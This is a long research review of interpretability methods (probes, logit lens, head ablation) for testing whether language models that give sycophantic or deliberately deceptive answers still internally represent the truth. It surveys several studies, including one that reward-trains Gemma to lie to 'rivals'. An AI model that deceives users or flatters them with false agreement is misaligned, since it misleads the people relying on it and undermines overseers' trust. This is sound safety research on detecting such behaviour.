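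In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini, in its opening instructions, that it was Qwen. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which looks like a lie, because without those instructions it says it is Gemini. But they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim without convincing evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When they instead wrote "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the claim once they told it that it could stop role-playing. They concluded that the plain instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself.

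If an instruction can do that, a user's remark such as "I'm fairly sure it's Venus" might also change what a model believes about planets. But a model has little to go on about its own name except what its developers tell it, and opening instructions are a natural place for them to do so. A user's hunch is a much weaker reason to revise a fact of astronomy. Smith and colleagues also found that models did not adopt implausible identities in the same way, which suggests that well-known facts make safer test cases than obscure ones.

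Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed a conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. True and false answers about chakras switched positions along that direction, while basic science facts mostly kept theirs. The model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. When the conversation was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the answers switched back and forth depending on which model was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than changed belief.

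On either reading, researchers can't assume that a model still believes after the user's remark what it believed under the plain prompt. They can at least ask the model other questions after the same remark. If it still says that Neptune has the longest year, it hasn't taken on a role in which it gets all astronomy wrong.

The objection weakens a charge of lying more than a charge of self-deception. A model that has come to believe the answer is Venus isn't lying when it says Venus. But Mele's first condition requires self-deceivers to acquire a false belief, so a change of belief is no reason to exclude the case. The change does make it more important to find out how it happened.

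### What a later answer shows

One apparent remedy is to ask the model again afterwards. Wu and colleagues did this with puzzles about who can contact whom, asking a hard question and then an easier one in the same conversation. They treated the answer to the easier question as the model's belief, so they counted a model as contradicting itself if it got the hard question wrong and the easier one right. They acknowledge that the model might have guessed on the hard question.

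Shkolnikov objects that the later answer doesn't establish what the model held earlier, even if the model wasn't guessing. The new question becomes part of the text the model processes, so the answer comes from a new internal state. An easier question may lead the model to work out something it hadn't before.

Shkolnikov demonstrated the problem by showing two models ten numbered options and telling them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, the models still named one, and their answers were spread over all ten. They could also report a real choice: when the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

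Unlike a secret number, a fact about the planets may already be stored in the model from training before anyone asks about it. If a model answers Venus and then correctly says that Mercury is closest to the Sun, it has that fact, but it may not have retrieved it when it answered Venus. The same limit applies to the screening questions, since they too come from separate runs with different text.

If a model answers Mercury across several wordings and every ordering of the options, but answers Venus when the only change is the user's remark, then the remark caused the error. Neither ignorance nor a habit of choosing B is a likely explanation. Researchers would need probes and interventions to test whether the model retrieved the correct answer while answering Venus.

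The experimenter can also estimate how much of a result luck could explain. Suppose that, after each question is asked twice independently, the model knows the answer to 60% of all questions and has guessed correctly both times on another 2.5%. If pressure again flips a fifth of the known answers and half of the guesses, guesses make up about 9% of the sycophantic answers. If a probe found no truth signal in 5% of the sycophantic answers, all of those failures could be guesses, but if it found none in half of them, guessing could not explain most of the failures.

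## Reading the truth from activations with probes

When a model answers Venus to agree with a user, a probe can test whether its activations still contain the information that Mercury is correct. Researchers train the probe on questions whose answers they know, then apply it to the sycophantic answers. Fitting the probe is easy, but it is hard to make sure that it detects truth rather than something that correlated with truth in the training questions.

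### Training and testing a probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a few thousand questions it knows and save the residual stream at the answer position, the last token before the model gives its letter. Do this at every layer, or every few layers.
2. Label each set of activations with the correct option, whatever the model answered.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the activations from each layer.
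4. Test the classifier on sycophantic answers to new questions.

If there are only two labels, such as true and false, the classifier is usually a logistic regression. Let x be the list of numbers in the residual stream. The probe's estimate of the probability that the label is "true" is

P(true | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w contains one weight for each number in x, w·x is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. To fit the probe, we choose w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The score z = w·x + b is the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 0 means a probability of 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. The weights also define the direction in activation space along which the probe's estimate rises fastest.

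For a four-option question, the probe can have separate weights for each letter, which produce four scores. If z_B is the score for B, the probe's probability for B is e^(z_B) divided by the sum of e^z over all four scores. The correct answers must be spread evenly over the letters, or the probe could do well by favoring the most common one.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used the two-label form at the answer position. The researchers trained a probe for each layer on 5,000 examples and tested it on another 5,000. They kept whole topics out of the training set so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorising words.

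Testing on new questions is essential because a probe has so many weights. The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers at each position, and a linear classifier with more weights than training examples can nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even randomly shuffled ones. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to tell whether Qwen2.5-7B had answered trivia questions correctly. Its AUROC was 1.000 on the training questions and 0.848 on new ones. Another of Tran's findings held in all 24 combinations of model and question set when Tran scored the probes on their training questions, but on new questions it clearly held for only two of six models.

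The choice of label matters too. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes probes that predict whether the model is being sycophantic, but a probe might do this just by detecting that the model agrees with the user. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by including cases where the user was right, so that agreeing was honest. These cases made up 29% of their non-sycophantic training examples.

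That share is too small to rule out the shortcut. A probe that detected only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the other 71% and tie with the 29%, which gives an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe scored 0.976 on new facts, so it had probably learned more than agreement. On arithmetic questions it scored 0.879, which is barely better than the shortcut if those questions had a similar mix. They acknowledge that they did not check for the shortcut.

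### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

Labelling by the correct answer does not solve the problem by itself, because on questions that a model knows and answers honestly, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give. A probe trained only on such questions may have learned to read either one. The two answers differ only when the model answers falsely, which is when researchers want to rely on the probe.

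Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to separate the two. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then says "I am your ally" or "I am your rival" and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial. In the trials below, K means 1 and L means 0.

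| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Letter the model should give | K | L |

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on this game. The model earned 1 point for answering an ally truthfully and lost 1 for answering falsely. With a rival, it earned 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a truthful one. After training, it answered rivals falsely on every trial and allies truthfully on at least 99.8% of trials.

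Jayabahu then trained two probes to read the secret bit from the same model's activations, one on about 350 ally trials and the other on 700 trials that mixed allies and rivals. On about 150 new rival trials, at the model's final layer, the probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 across three separately trained copies of the model. The probe trained on both scored 1.000 in all three.

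A score of 0.006 means that the probe ranks the trials almost perfectly in the wrong order, because of the labels. It is not a sign that the model had hidden or lost the truth, since a probe that had found nothing would score about 0.5.

On ally trials the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Training a probe to read the bit is therefore the same calculation as training it to read the prescribed answer, and produces the same weights. Now take a random rival trial whose bit is 1, with probe score s₁, and another whose bit is 0, with score s₀. As a reader of the truth, the probe has

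AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

On rival trials the prescribed answer is the opposite of the bit, so the trials change places:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

The two AUROCs add up to exactly 1 because either one of the two scores is higher or they are equal. The probe that scored 0.006 for the truth therefore scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so despite its name, it was an excellent probe for the prescribed answer.

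The accuracy of the probe trained on both kinds of trial shows that the activations contained something more directly related to the bit than the prescribed answer and who was asking. A weighted sum of those two facts can't give the bit, because the prescribed answer matches the bit when an ally asks and is its opposite when a rival asks. Reversing the sign of the first probe wouldn't give the same result either, because it would then be right about rivals and wrong about allies. The second probe had twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

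The result also depended on depth. In the earlier layers, the probe trained on allies read the bit correctly on rival trials. In one copy of the model, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 to 0.008 at layer 27. But probes trained on allies don't always follow the prescribed answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B sometimes learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and for those models the probe trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. Researchers can't tell in advance from perfect performance on honest examples whether a probe will follow the bit or the prescribed answer.

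Training a probe only on false answers wouldn't help. When Long and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B to be deceptive, its accuracy on simple statements fell from about 97% to 10%. A probe trained under that prompt could still predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False", which they took as a sign that the factual information survived. But when 90% of the answers are false, a probe for the model's output is almost the same as a truth probe with the sign reversed, so its success doesn't show that the model represents the truth separately from its answer.

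Tran's trivia questions suggest that a similar confusion can arise outside such games. After a user insisted on a wrong answer, the AUROC of Tran's probe on new questions fell from 0.848 to 0.649, but Qwen2.5-7B did not seem to lose track of which answers were right. When Tran asked the model whether its own answer was true, its judgments separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before (0.852, then 0.862). The probe's score also rose when Tran merely asked the model again and it kept a wrong answer. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model sticks to an answer, which happened to correlate with being right when the model first answered. This finding held for only two of the six models.

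### Training a new probe for each prompt

Jayabahu found that training a new probe for each kind of pressure can create differences that a single probe doesn't show. Llama-3.1-8B, with no special training, played a version of the game under 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials under one wording and applied it unchanged to the other 14. On rival trials, its AUROC was never below 0.875, while the AUROCs of new probes trained on each wording's ally trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

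The new and unchanged probes differed most under one wording. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. The model and its activations were the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the probes. Someone who had seen only the new probes' scores might have concluded that this wording made the model hide the truth.

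The same could happen with "I'm fairly sure it's Venus" and "I'm certain it's Venus". If a new probe scored lower under the second remark, that wouldn't show that stronger pressure had weakened the truth signal. But an unchanged probe isn't always better. When Jayabahu moved a probe from the original game to a version where the model had to infer the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000, so it is safest to report results from both new and unchanged probes.

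### Training on sycophantic answers

For sycophancy, the equivalent of mixing allies and rivals is to train on three kinds of case, all labelled with the correct answer:

| User names | Model answers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Mercury | Mercury |
| Venus | Mercury | Mercury |
| Venus | Venus | Mercury |

A probe that reads the model's answer fails on the last case, and one that rules out whatever the user named fails on the first. Combining them doesn't help, because the user and the model agree in both cases. If the letters and planets vary enough, only information about which answer is correct can separate honest from sycophantic agreement.

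Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared these two kinds of agreement on simple facts and sums that the models could answer correctly. In layers 5 to 15 of Qwen3-30B, their probes mostly separated agreement from disagreement. By layers 20 to 30, they separated sycophantic from honest agreement with an AUROC above 0.97, although both kinds of reply repeated the user's claim. But the model almost never gave a sycophantic answer to these questions unless the researchers altered its activations, so nearly all the sycophantic replies must have been supplied to it. The result therefore shows that the model's activations can reflect the falsity of a reply in its own turn, but not what happens when the model produces such a reply itself.

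Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used answers that the model had chosen. They asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions from MMLU, first with no user opinion, then with a short biography of an expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, and the answer that expert believed was correct. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had initially been right or confident.

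They paired each switch with a control that had the same question and biography, but in which the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agreed with the expert in both, so a probe couldn't tell them apart by agreement alone. The original answer could be wrong, in which case the switch is not sycophantic in the sense used here, but the results were much the same when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

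Ying and colleagues also trained probes on five kinds of plain true and false statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic answers. A probe trained on the sycophantic answers also transferred poorly to the plain statements, scoring 0.60 on definitions, for example. But a probe trained on all the kinds of data, including the sycophantic answers, did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe.

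They conclude that models represent truth along directions of varying generality. Some directions separate true from false for nearly every kind of statement, some for a few kinds and some for only one. To find the specific ones, they repeatedly trained a probe on many kinds of data and removed its direction from the activations. After removing 21 shared directions, they could still train probes that separated true from false within one kind of data, but most of these performed close to chance on the others. On this view, a probe trained on one kind of statement learns a mixture of general and specific directions, and may fail on other kinds even though a general direction exists.

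The general directions may have a less interesting explanation, which Ying and colleagues also raise. Suppose a model marks false statements about planets in one part of its activations and sycophantic answers in another. A probe that added the two signals would detect both, even if nothing in the model connected them. Training a probe on everything therefore shows that one set of weights can detect both, but not that the model represents a sycophantic answer as it does any other falsehood.

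Chat training may partly explain the poor transfer. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the version of Llama-3.3-70B without chat training and 0.62 in the chat version. But in two Qwen models, the gap appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalised large weights more heavily. Transfer can also fail between two kinds of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, another 2026 paper, reports that probes trained on sycophancy about facts scored 0.91 on sycophancy about opinions in Gemma-3-12B, but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B.

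For self-deception, the most useful part of Ying and colleagues' result is that the combined probe succeeded where the probes trained on plain statements scored only 0.55. If they had tried only the plain-statement probes, the truth would have seemed to disappear from the activations when the model gave in to the expert, but the activations still distinguished a switch from an honest agreement. Ying and colleagues averaged the activations over the model's reply, so this distinction could have formed after the model had settled on its answer. A probe at the answer position would better test what was available beforehand.

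### Information the model may not use

In Jayabahu's main game, the prompt contains the secret bit, and the probe trained on both kinds of trial could decode it by layer 4. The probe may simply have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. The planet question is different because the prompt lists Mercury without marking it as correct.

Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to work out the bit. The prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In Gemma-2-9B the probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it was probably not reading a copied word. But this model was only following an instruction to deceive rivals. It gave them false answers 54.5% of the time and answered allies correctly 73.3% of the time. Reward training failed in three attempts to make a model deceive reliably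 in this version.

Even a probe that reads the truth perfectly doesn't show that the model uses that information. Jayabahu tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. In the Gemma model that always deceived rivals, adding the direction from the better truth probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was larger than the typical residual stream.

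Steering along the direction had some effect in a version of Gemma that had only been told to deceive. At layer 32, it moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% on rival trials where the bit was 1. Steering along the direction from the probe trained only on allies moved the share between 16% and 93%, although that direction was a worse guide to the truth. These experiments don't settle what either direction does in normal use, because applying the same push on every trial may just make the model more inclined to answer 1.

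Removing a direction also doesn't always remove the information it carries. When Jayabahu removed one, the model's answers didn't change, but a new probe trained on the altered activations could still read the bit perfectly. Researchers who remove a truth signal should therefore train a new probe afterwards. If that probe still finds the correct answer, the model's unchanged answer doesn't show whether the truth was a guide, a competitor or unused.

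Ying and colleagues found a similar gap between reading and steering. They measured how much their directions helped Llama-3.1-8B prefer correct answers to wrong ones on factual questions. The effects were small. Most of the specific directions helped, and the average across all of them was an increase of about 5% in the odds of the correct answer. The general direction lowered the odds by about 7%. A direction that is good for detecting falsehoods may have little to do with how the model produces them.

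### Interpreting a score on sycophantic answers

Four-option questions have an advantage over Jayabahu's game, because knowing that Venus is wrong doesn't reveal that Mercury is right. Suppose that the user names Venus and the model answers Venus. Researchers can compare the probe's score for Mercury with its score for each wrong planet, counting a win as 1 and a tie as a half. Different kinds of probe would then give these results:

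| What the probe has learned to read | Mercury against Venus | Mercury against Earth or Mars | Average over all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model's answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Any answer the user did not name | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Nothing relevant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A probe could produce an average of 0.67 without using any information about planets, if it had learned only the pattern that users in the sycophantic examples are wrong. The comparison with Earth and Mars is more informative because neither the user nor the model has mentioned them.

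If the probe reliably scores the correct answer (such as Mercury) above wrong ones (such as Earth and Mars) on new questions, the activations contain information about the correct answer while the model is giving the false one. This rules out a failure to retrieve the truth, at least at that layer. But a high score doesn't favour Davidson's account or Mele's until researchers have altered the signal to find out whether it helps produce the false answer or works against it.

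A probe can score at chance even when the activations encode the truth. It may have been trained on the wrong kind of example, as Ying and colleagues' probes were, or it may be reading the wrong layer, or the information may be in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The best check is to apply the same probe to questions where the user named Venus and the model still answered Mercury. If it fails there too, the probe is probably inadequate.

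If the probe works there and fails only on the sycophantic answers, the most likely explanation is that the model did not retrieve the truth. Mele and Bermúdez can both accept that. This result would count against Davidson's account of those answers only if probes also failed at earlier layers. The sample also has to be large enough. One of the models screened earlier gave only 12 sycophantic answers. With that few, a probe guessing at random among four options would get at least six right about one time in twenty.

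If a probe trained only on honest examples scores below chance, the more likely explanation is that it tracks the model's answer, which is false in every sycophantic case. It is less likely that the model represents the truth and suppresses it, which would support Davidson's account. Researchers would need to train a probe on all three kinds of case before a below-chance score could favour any of the accounts.

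It would be more interesting if a probe that reads the model's answer consistently scored Mercury below Earth and Mars. The model would then be giving a lower score to the correct answer in particular, as the truth-as-guide account predicts. But the logits would show the same pattern without a probe, and a model that merely avoided the most familiar planet could also produce it.

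## Evidence that models register the error and agree anyway

A model's activations can contain the truth without the model using it. Some researchers make the stronger claim that when a model gives a false answer, it has first worked out the correct one, which later processing overrides. If they are right, sycophantic answers should show the pattern of truth as competitor.

### The origin of the override hypothesis

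In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied models that imitate mistakes in their prompts. They gave models up to 40 wrongly labelled examples of a classification task, followed by a new item to classify. In a toy version, the examples might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", with "beet" as the new item. They conjectured that the model knows the right label in such cases but outputs the wrong one.

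Researchers used the logit lens to read off the leading answer after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples in the prompt were right or wrong. From a "critical layer" onward, accuracy fell if the examples were wrong. When the researchers removed everything after layer 16 of GPT-J, an early open model, its average accuracy after wrong examples rose from 37% to 48%. Its accuracy after correct examples fell by less than two percentage points.

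They traced part of the damage to five attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier items and copy them. Zeroing these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones, so the heads push the model towards the false answer.

After 40 consistent examples, a model might reasonably treat "sport" as the word for vegetables in that prompt. Halawi and colleagues tested a version of this objection by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" in one task with "A" and "B". The early layers then did no better than chance, so the ordinary meaning of the labels had mattered. But this doesn't show that the model still treated its final answer as false, since it could have revised its answer after taking the examples into account.

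### Finding the shared heads

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) is the most extensive attempt to extend the idea to sycophancy. It covers twelve models with publicly available weights, made by Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft. The models have between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Pandey used two tasks, with different trivia questions in each. In the sycophancy task, the user says "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?" In the task Pandey calls "factual lying", the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each task has a version with the right answer and a version with a wrong one. Pandey uses "lying" only for a signal that separates true from false statements, and makes no claim about intent.

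To rank the attention heads, Pandey averaged each head's output at the end of the prompt, separately for the right and wrong versions. A head's score is the size of the difference,

importance = ‖m_wrong − m_right‖,

where m is the average list of numbers that the head adds to the residual stream. For a model with N heads, Pandey then took the top √N from each task's ranking. Two random selections of that size would have about one head in common. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same for both tasks. The overlap ranged from 40% in Microsoft's Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%.

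Chen and colleagues object that heads found in this way "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion". They are right about the ranking, which never compares a sycophantic reply with an honest one. Both tasks compare true content with false content, so the overlap mainly shows that a model uses many of the same heads to respond to a falsehood, whether a user asserts it or it appears in a plain statement. It is therefore doubtful that these heads cause sycophancy, but they are good candidates for the truth signal that a test of Davidson's and Mele's accounts needs.

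The overlap is also less specific than it looks. Many of the same heads ranked highly when the user gave an opinion on a question with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Their output to the residual stream was nearly unrelated to their output on factual questions, so one head can evidently serve different functions. When Pandey ranked heads by how much patching each one changed the answer, the top 15 for the two tasks shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

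### Instructed lying and individual connections

Pandey also ranked heads on prompts that tell the model to lie. In seven models, between 25% and 74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for instructed lying. This comparison is harder to interpret because the dishonest prompt tells the model to assert a particular wrong answer, while the honest one only asks it to answer truthfully. A head could respond to the instruction to lie, or to the mention of an answer, without detecting that the answer is wrong.

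Two tasks can also share heads but use them differently. Pandey therefore used path patching, which changes what one head passes to a single later head, or directly to the output, and leaves other connections unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy and on true-or-false judgments had a correlation of 0.993. Over 216 connections, the effects on instructed lying had a correlation of 0.973 with those on sycophancy and 0.996 with those on true-or-false judgments. In Phi-4, the correlation between sycophancy and true-or-false judgments was 0.993 over 229 connections, and both correlations with instructed lying were at least 0.988 over 38 connections.

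A few very strong connections can produce correlations this high even if the rest differ. Phi-4's connections also provide little evidence about how a model detects an error and then agrees, because Phi-4 agreed with wrong users only about 1% of the time and mostly pointed out the error.

### Silencing the heads

In the central experiment, Pandey set the output of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero. The share of users' false claims that the model agreed with rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge.

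The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Silencing the heads that carry Gemma's recognition of the error made it agree almost three times as often, so those heads had been reducing agreement. If Gemma had used that recognition to produce the agreement, silencing them should have made it agree less. The result fits truth as competitor rather than truth as guide, though Pandey doesn't draw that distinction.

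Pandey describes the heads inconsistently. Pandey writes in one passage that the model needs them to resist user pressure, which matches the experiment, but in the conclusion that the heads which recognise a falsehood also "drive agreement" with it. The second description suggests that silencing the heads would reduce agreement, but in Gemma-2-2B silencing them increased it.

Another experiment gives the wording some support. Pandey switched off every attention head and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. Restoring two heads returned Gemma-2-2B's sycophancy to its normal level, and restoring a single head out of 1,600 raised Phi-4's from 1% to 41%. But a model with one or two working heads can hardly relate the user's answer to the question, so its "yes" may depend little on the claim. A useful check would be whether it says "yes" just as often to users who are right.

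Pandey also silenced the shared heads in five other models and, for comparison, other heads with equally large output weights. The table shows how much silencing changed the difference between the logits for agreeing and disagreeing (agree minus disagree), so a positive number means more agreement.

| Model | Shared heads silenced | Effect of shared heads | Effect of matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
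| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 |

The shared heads reduce agreement in five of the six models, all except Qwen3-8B. In Mistral-7B, they reduce it only slightly more than the matched heads do.

In another experiment, similar to the test of altering the truth signal, Pandey took the shared heads' activations from a prompt where the user was right and inserted them into one where the user was wrong. In Mistral-7B and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, this moved the output between 13% and 19% of the way towards the reply to a correct user. Doing the same with random heads moved it by at most 1%. So a signal that the user is right makes agreement more likely, as the truth-as-competitor account predicts.

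None of this rules out that truth guides models' answers in other settings. These prompts are not a fair test of that, because the user names the wrong answer in them.

### Whether Gemma knew the answers

Gemma-2-2B classifies 69% of the true-or-false statements correctly, but guessing would get 50%. If it either knows an answer or guesses, it knows the answer for only 38% of the statements and gets half of the other 62% right by luck.

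Pandey's sycophancy rates appear to cover all the trivia questions, including those Gemma could not answer. If the same 38% figure applies to this full set, Gemma lacked the knowledge to judge the other 62% of the questions. Its original sycophantic answers, on 28% of the questions, could all have been among those. In that case, Gemma could not have registered the errors it agreed with.

After Pandey silenced the heads, Gemma agreed with 81% of the false claims. At least 19 percentage points of that must come from questions it could judge, so it agreed with the false claim on at least half of those questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the heads prevent agreement when the model knows better, but weaker evidence that the model knows better when it is sycophantic in normal use. Screening the questions first, as Chen and colleagues did, would have fixed this weakness.

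Removing a truth signal completely should make a model worse at plain factual questions. Gemma's accuracy stayed stable, so the truth must still have been available elsewhere in the model, and the heads are at most one route by which it affects the reply to a user.

The heads might also carry the reply itself. Pandey checked which words the shared direction makes more likely in Gemma. One end favours words like "none" and "neither", and the other favours "yup", "agreed" and "yes". Gemma usually tells wrong users that they are wrong, so a direction that separates wrong users from right ones will also tend to separate "no" from "yes". Removing a push towards "no" would increase agreement even if the heads only passed on a result computed elsewhere in the model. The same problem arose in Jayabahu's game, where a probe for the secret bit turned out to read the prescribed answer.

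### The case of Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B agreed with every false claim in Pandey's test set. Its accuracy on true-or-false statements was 50% before and after Pandey silenced the heads. Half of the statements are true, so a model that always answered "True" would get the same score. Pandey lists the unchanged figure as evidence that factual ability survives, but a score that starts at chance can't show that.

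Qwen3-8B's activations were more informative than its answers. Pandey trained a probe to separate prompts where the user was wrong from prompts where the user was right, then tested it on plain true and false statements about other questions, with an AUROC of 0.85. If Qwen3-8B also agreed with all the wrong users in the training prompts, the probe can't simply have learned whether the model was about to say "yes" or "no", although it might have detected a weaker "yes". This is probably the study's best evidence that a model registers an error while agreeing with it.

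Silencing the shared heads then lowered Qwen3-8B's sycophancy by 61 percentage points. On its own, this result fits truth as guide. But the heads might just support a habit of saying "yes", and another result makes this more likely. Pandey also replaced each head's output with its average, which removes the head's information about the particular prompt but keeps its constant contribution. The model still agreed every time. Pandey attributes the lack of change to the 100% starting rate, but that could hide only an increase. If the model had been using the truth in these heads to produce agreement, the replacement should have lowered the rate.

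Of the two most informative models, Gemma-2-2B has heads that clearly oppose agreement, but it may not have known the answers when it was sycophantic. There is better evidence that Qwen3-8B registered the error, but no sign that this signal opposed the agreement.

### Uneven transfer between probes

Probes trained on Pandey's sycophancy prompts transferred about as well in Gemma-2-2B (0.83) and Mistral-7B (0.84) as in Qwen3-8B, but much less well in Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.61). Ying and colleagues had found poor transfer between sycophantic answers and plain statements. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* also reports little overlap between its sycophancy direction and directions for truth.

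Pandey suggests that probes trained on the whole residual stream fit details specific to one task, while a simple difference of averages isolates what the tasks share. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes that transferred well were also logistic regressions on the residual stream. A likelier reason is that the labels differ. Pandey trained probes on whether the user's claim was false, regardless of how the model replied, while the other two studies trained them on whether the model gave in. A model could represent a user's false claim much like any other false statement, but represent its own false answer differently.

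### Larger models and the timing of the override

The averaging test also failed in the largest models. When Pandey replaced the outputs of 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages, sycophancy rose by 3.5 percentage points (confidence interval −10 to +17). In Llama-3.3-70B, it rose by 3 points. The same procedure had statistically clear effects in all three Gemma models.

Pandey attributes the Llama-3.1 result to redundancy, since the 57 heads are about 1% of the total and others may carry the same information. This is plausible, and removing a whole direction from the residual stream, which affects every head that writes along it, did increase sycophancy in both Llama models. But if other heads carry the same information, the 57 aren't necessary at this scale, and the test of necessity would also have failed if they mattered little. For Llama-3.3, Pandey says that a starting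 rate of 3.5% left little room for change, but the rate could still have risen a lot, as truth as competitor predicts it would.

There is also little direct evidence that models favor the correct answer in earlier layers and switch to the wrong one in later layers. Pandey divided the prompts in which the user was wrong into those where the model resisted and those where it gave in, then used the logit lens to measure, at each layer, how much the model's preference for one reply over the other differed between the two groups. In Gemma-2-2B the difference peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 by the end. In Mistral-7B it fell from a peak of 6.6 to 3.5, though the peak came only two layers before the end. In Llama-3.1-70B it was largest at the final layer.

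Pandey takes the earlier peaks in the two smaller models as a sign that they reach the correct answer and then override it. But the difference between resistant and sycophantic cases can shrink without an override. Suppose the log-odds of the correct reply in the middle layers are +12 when the model resists and −8 when it gives in, and that by the end they are +5 and −4. The difference falls from 20 to 9, yet the correct reply was never ahead in the sycophantic cases. Evidence that the model overrides the correct answer, rather than never forming it, would have to come from the sycophantic cases alone.

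### What survives further training

Meta trained Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B from the same base model but gave the second newer chat training. Pandey found that sycophancy fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the number of shared heads in the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. Pandey concludes that the newer training masks the circuit without removing it.

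"Masks" would be the right word if the circuit caused sycophancy, but good training should preserve a circuit that holds sycophancy back. With the direction removed, the older model agrees with 49.5% of false claims and the newer one with 30.5%, so the difference between them shrinks from 35.5 points to 19. Nearly half of the improvement therefore seems to depend on the direction. The newer training may have weakened the push to agree, as Pandey argues, but it probably also gave the error signal more weight.

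Pandey tested persistence more directly by training two models against sycophancy with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. The 1,000 training pairs favoured correcting users when they were wrong and agreeing when they were right. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. In both models, the AUROC of probes trained on sycophancy and tested on true-or-false statements changed by less than 0.03, within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. A control with shuffled preferences changed it even less.

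Transfer in Gemma started at only 0.674, so there was less to preserve. The starting rate of 52% is also well above the 28% in the silencing experiment on the same model, which suggests the measured rate depends a good deal on the set-up.

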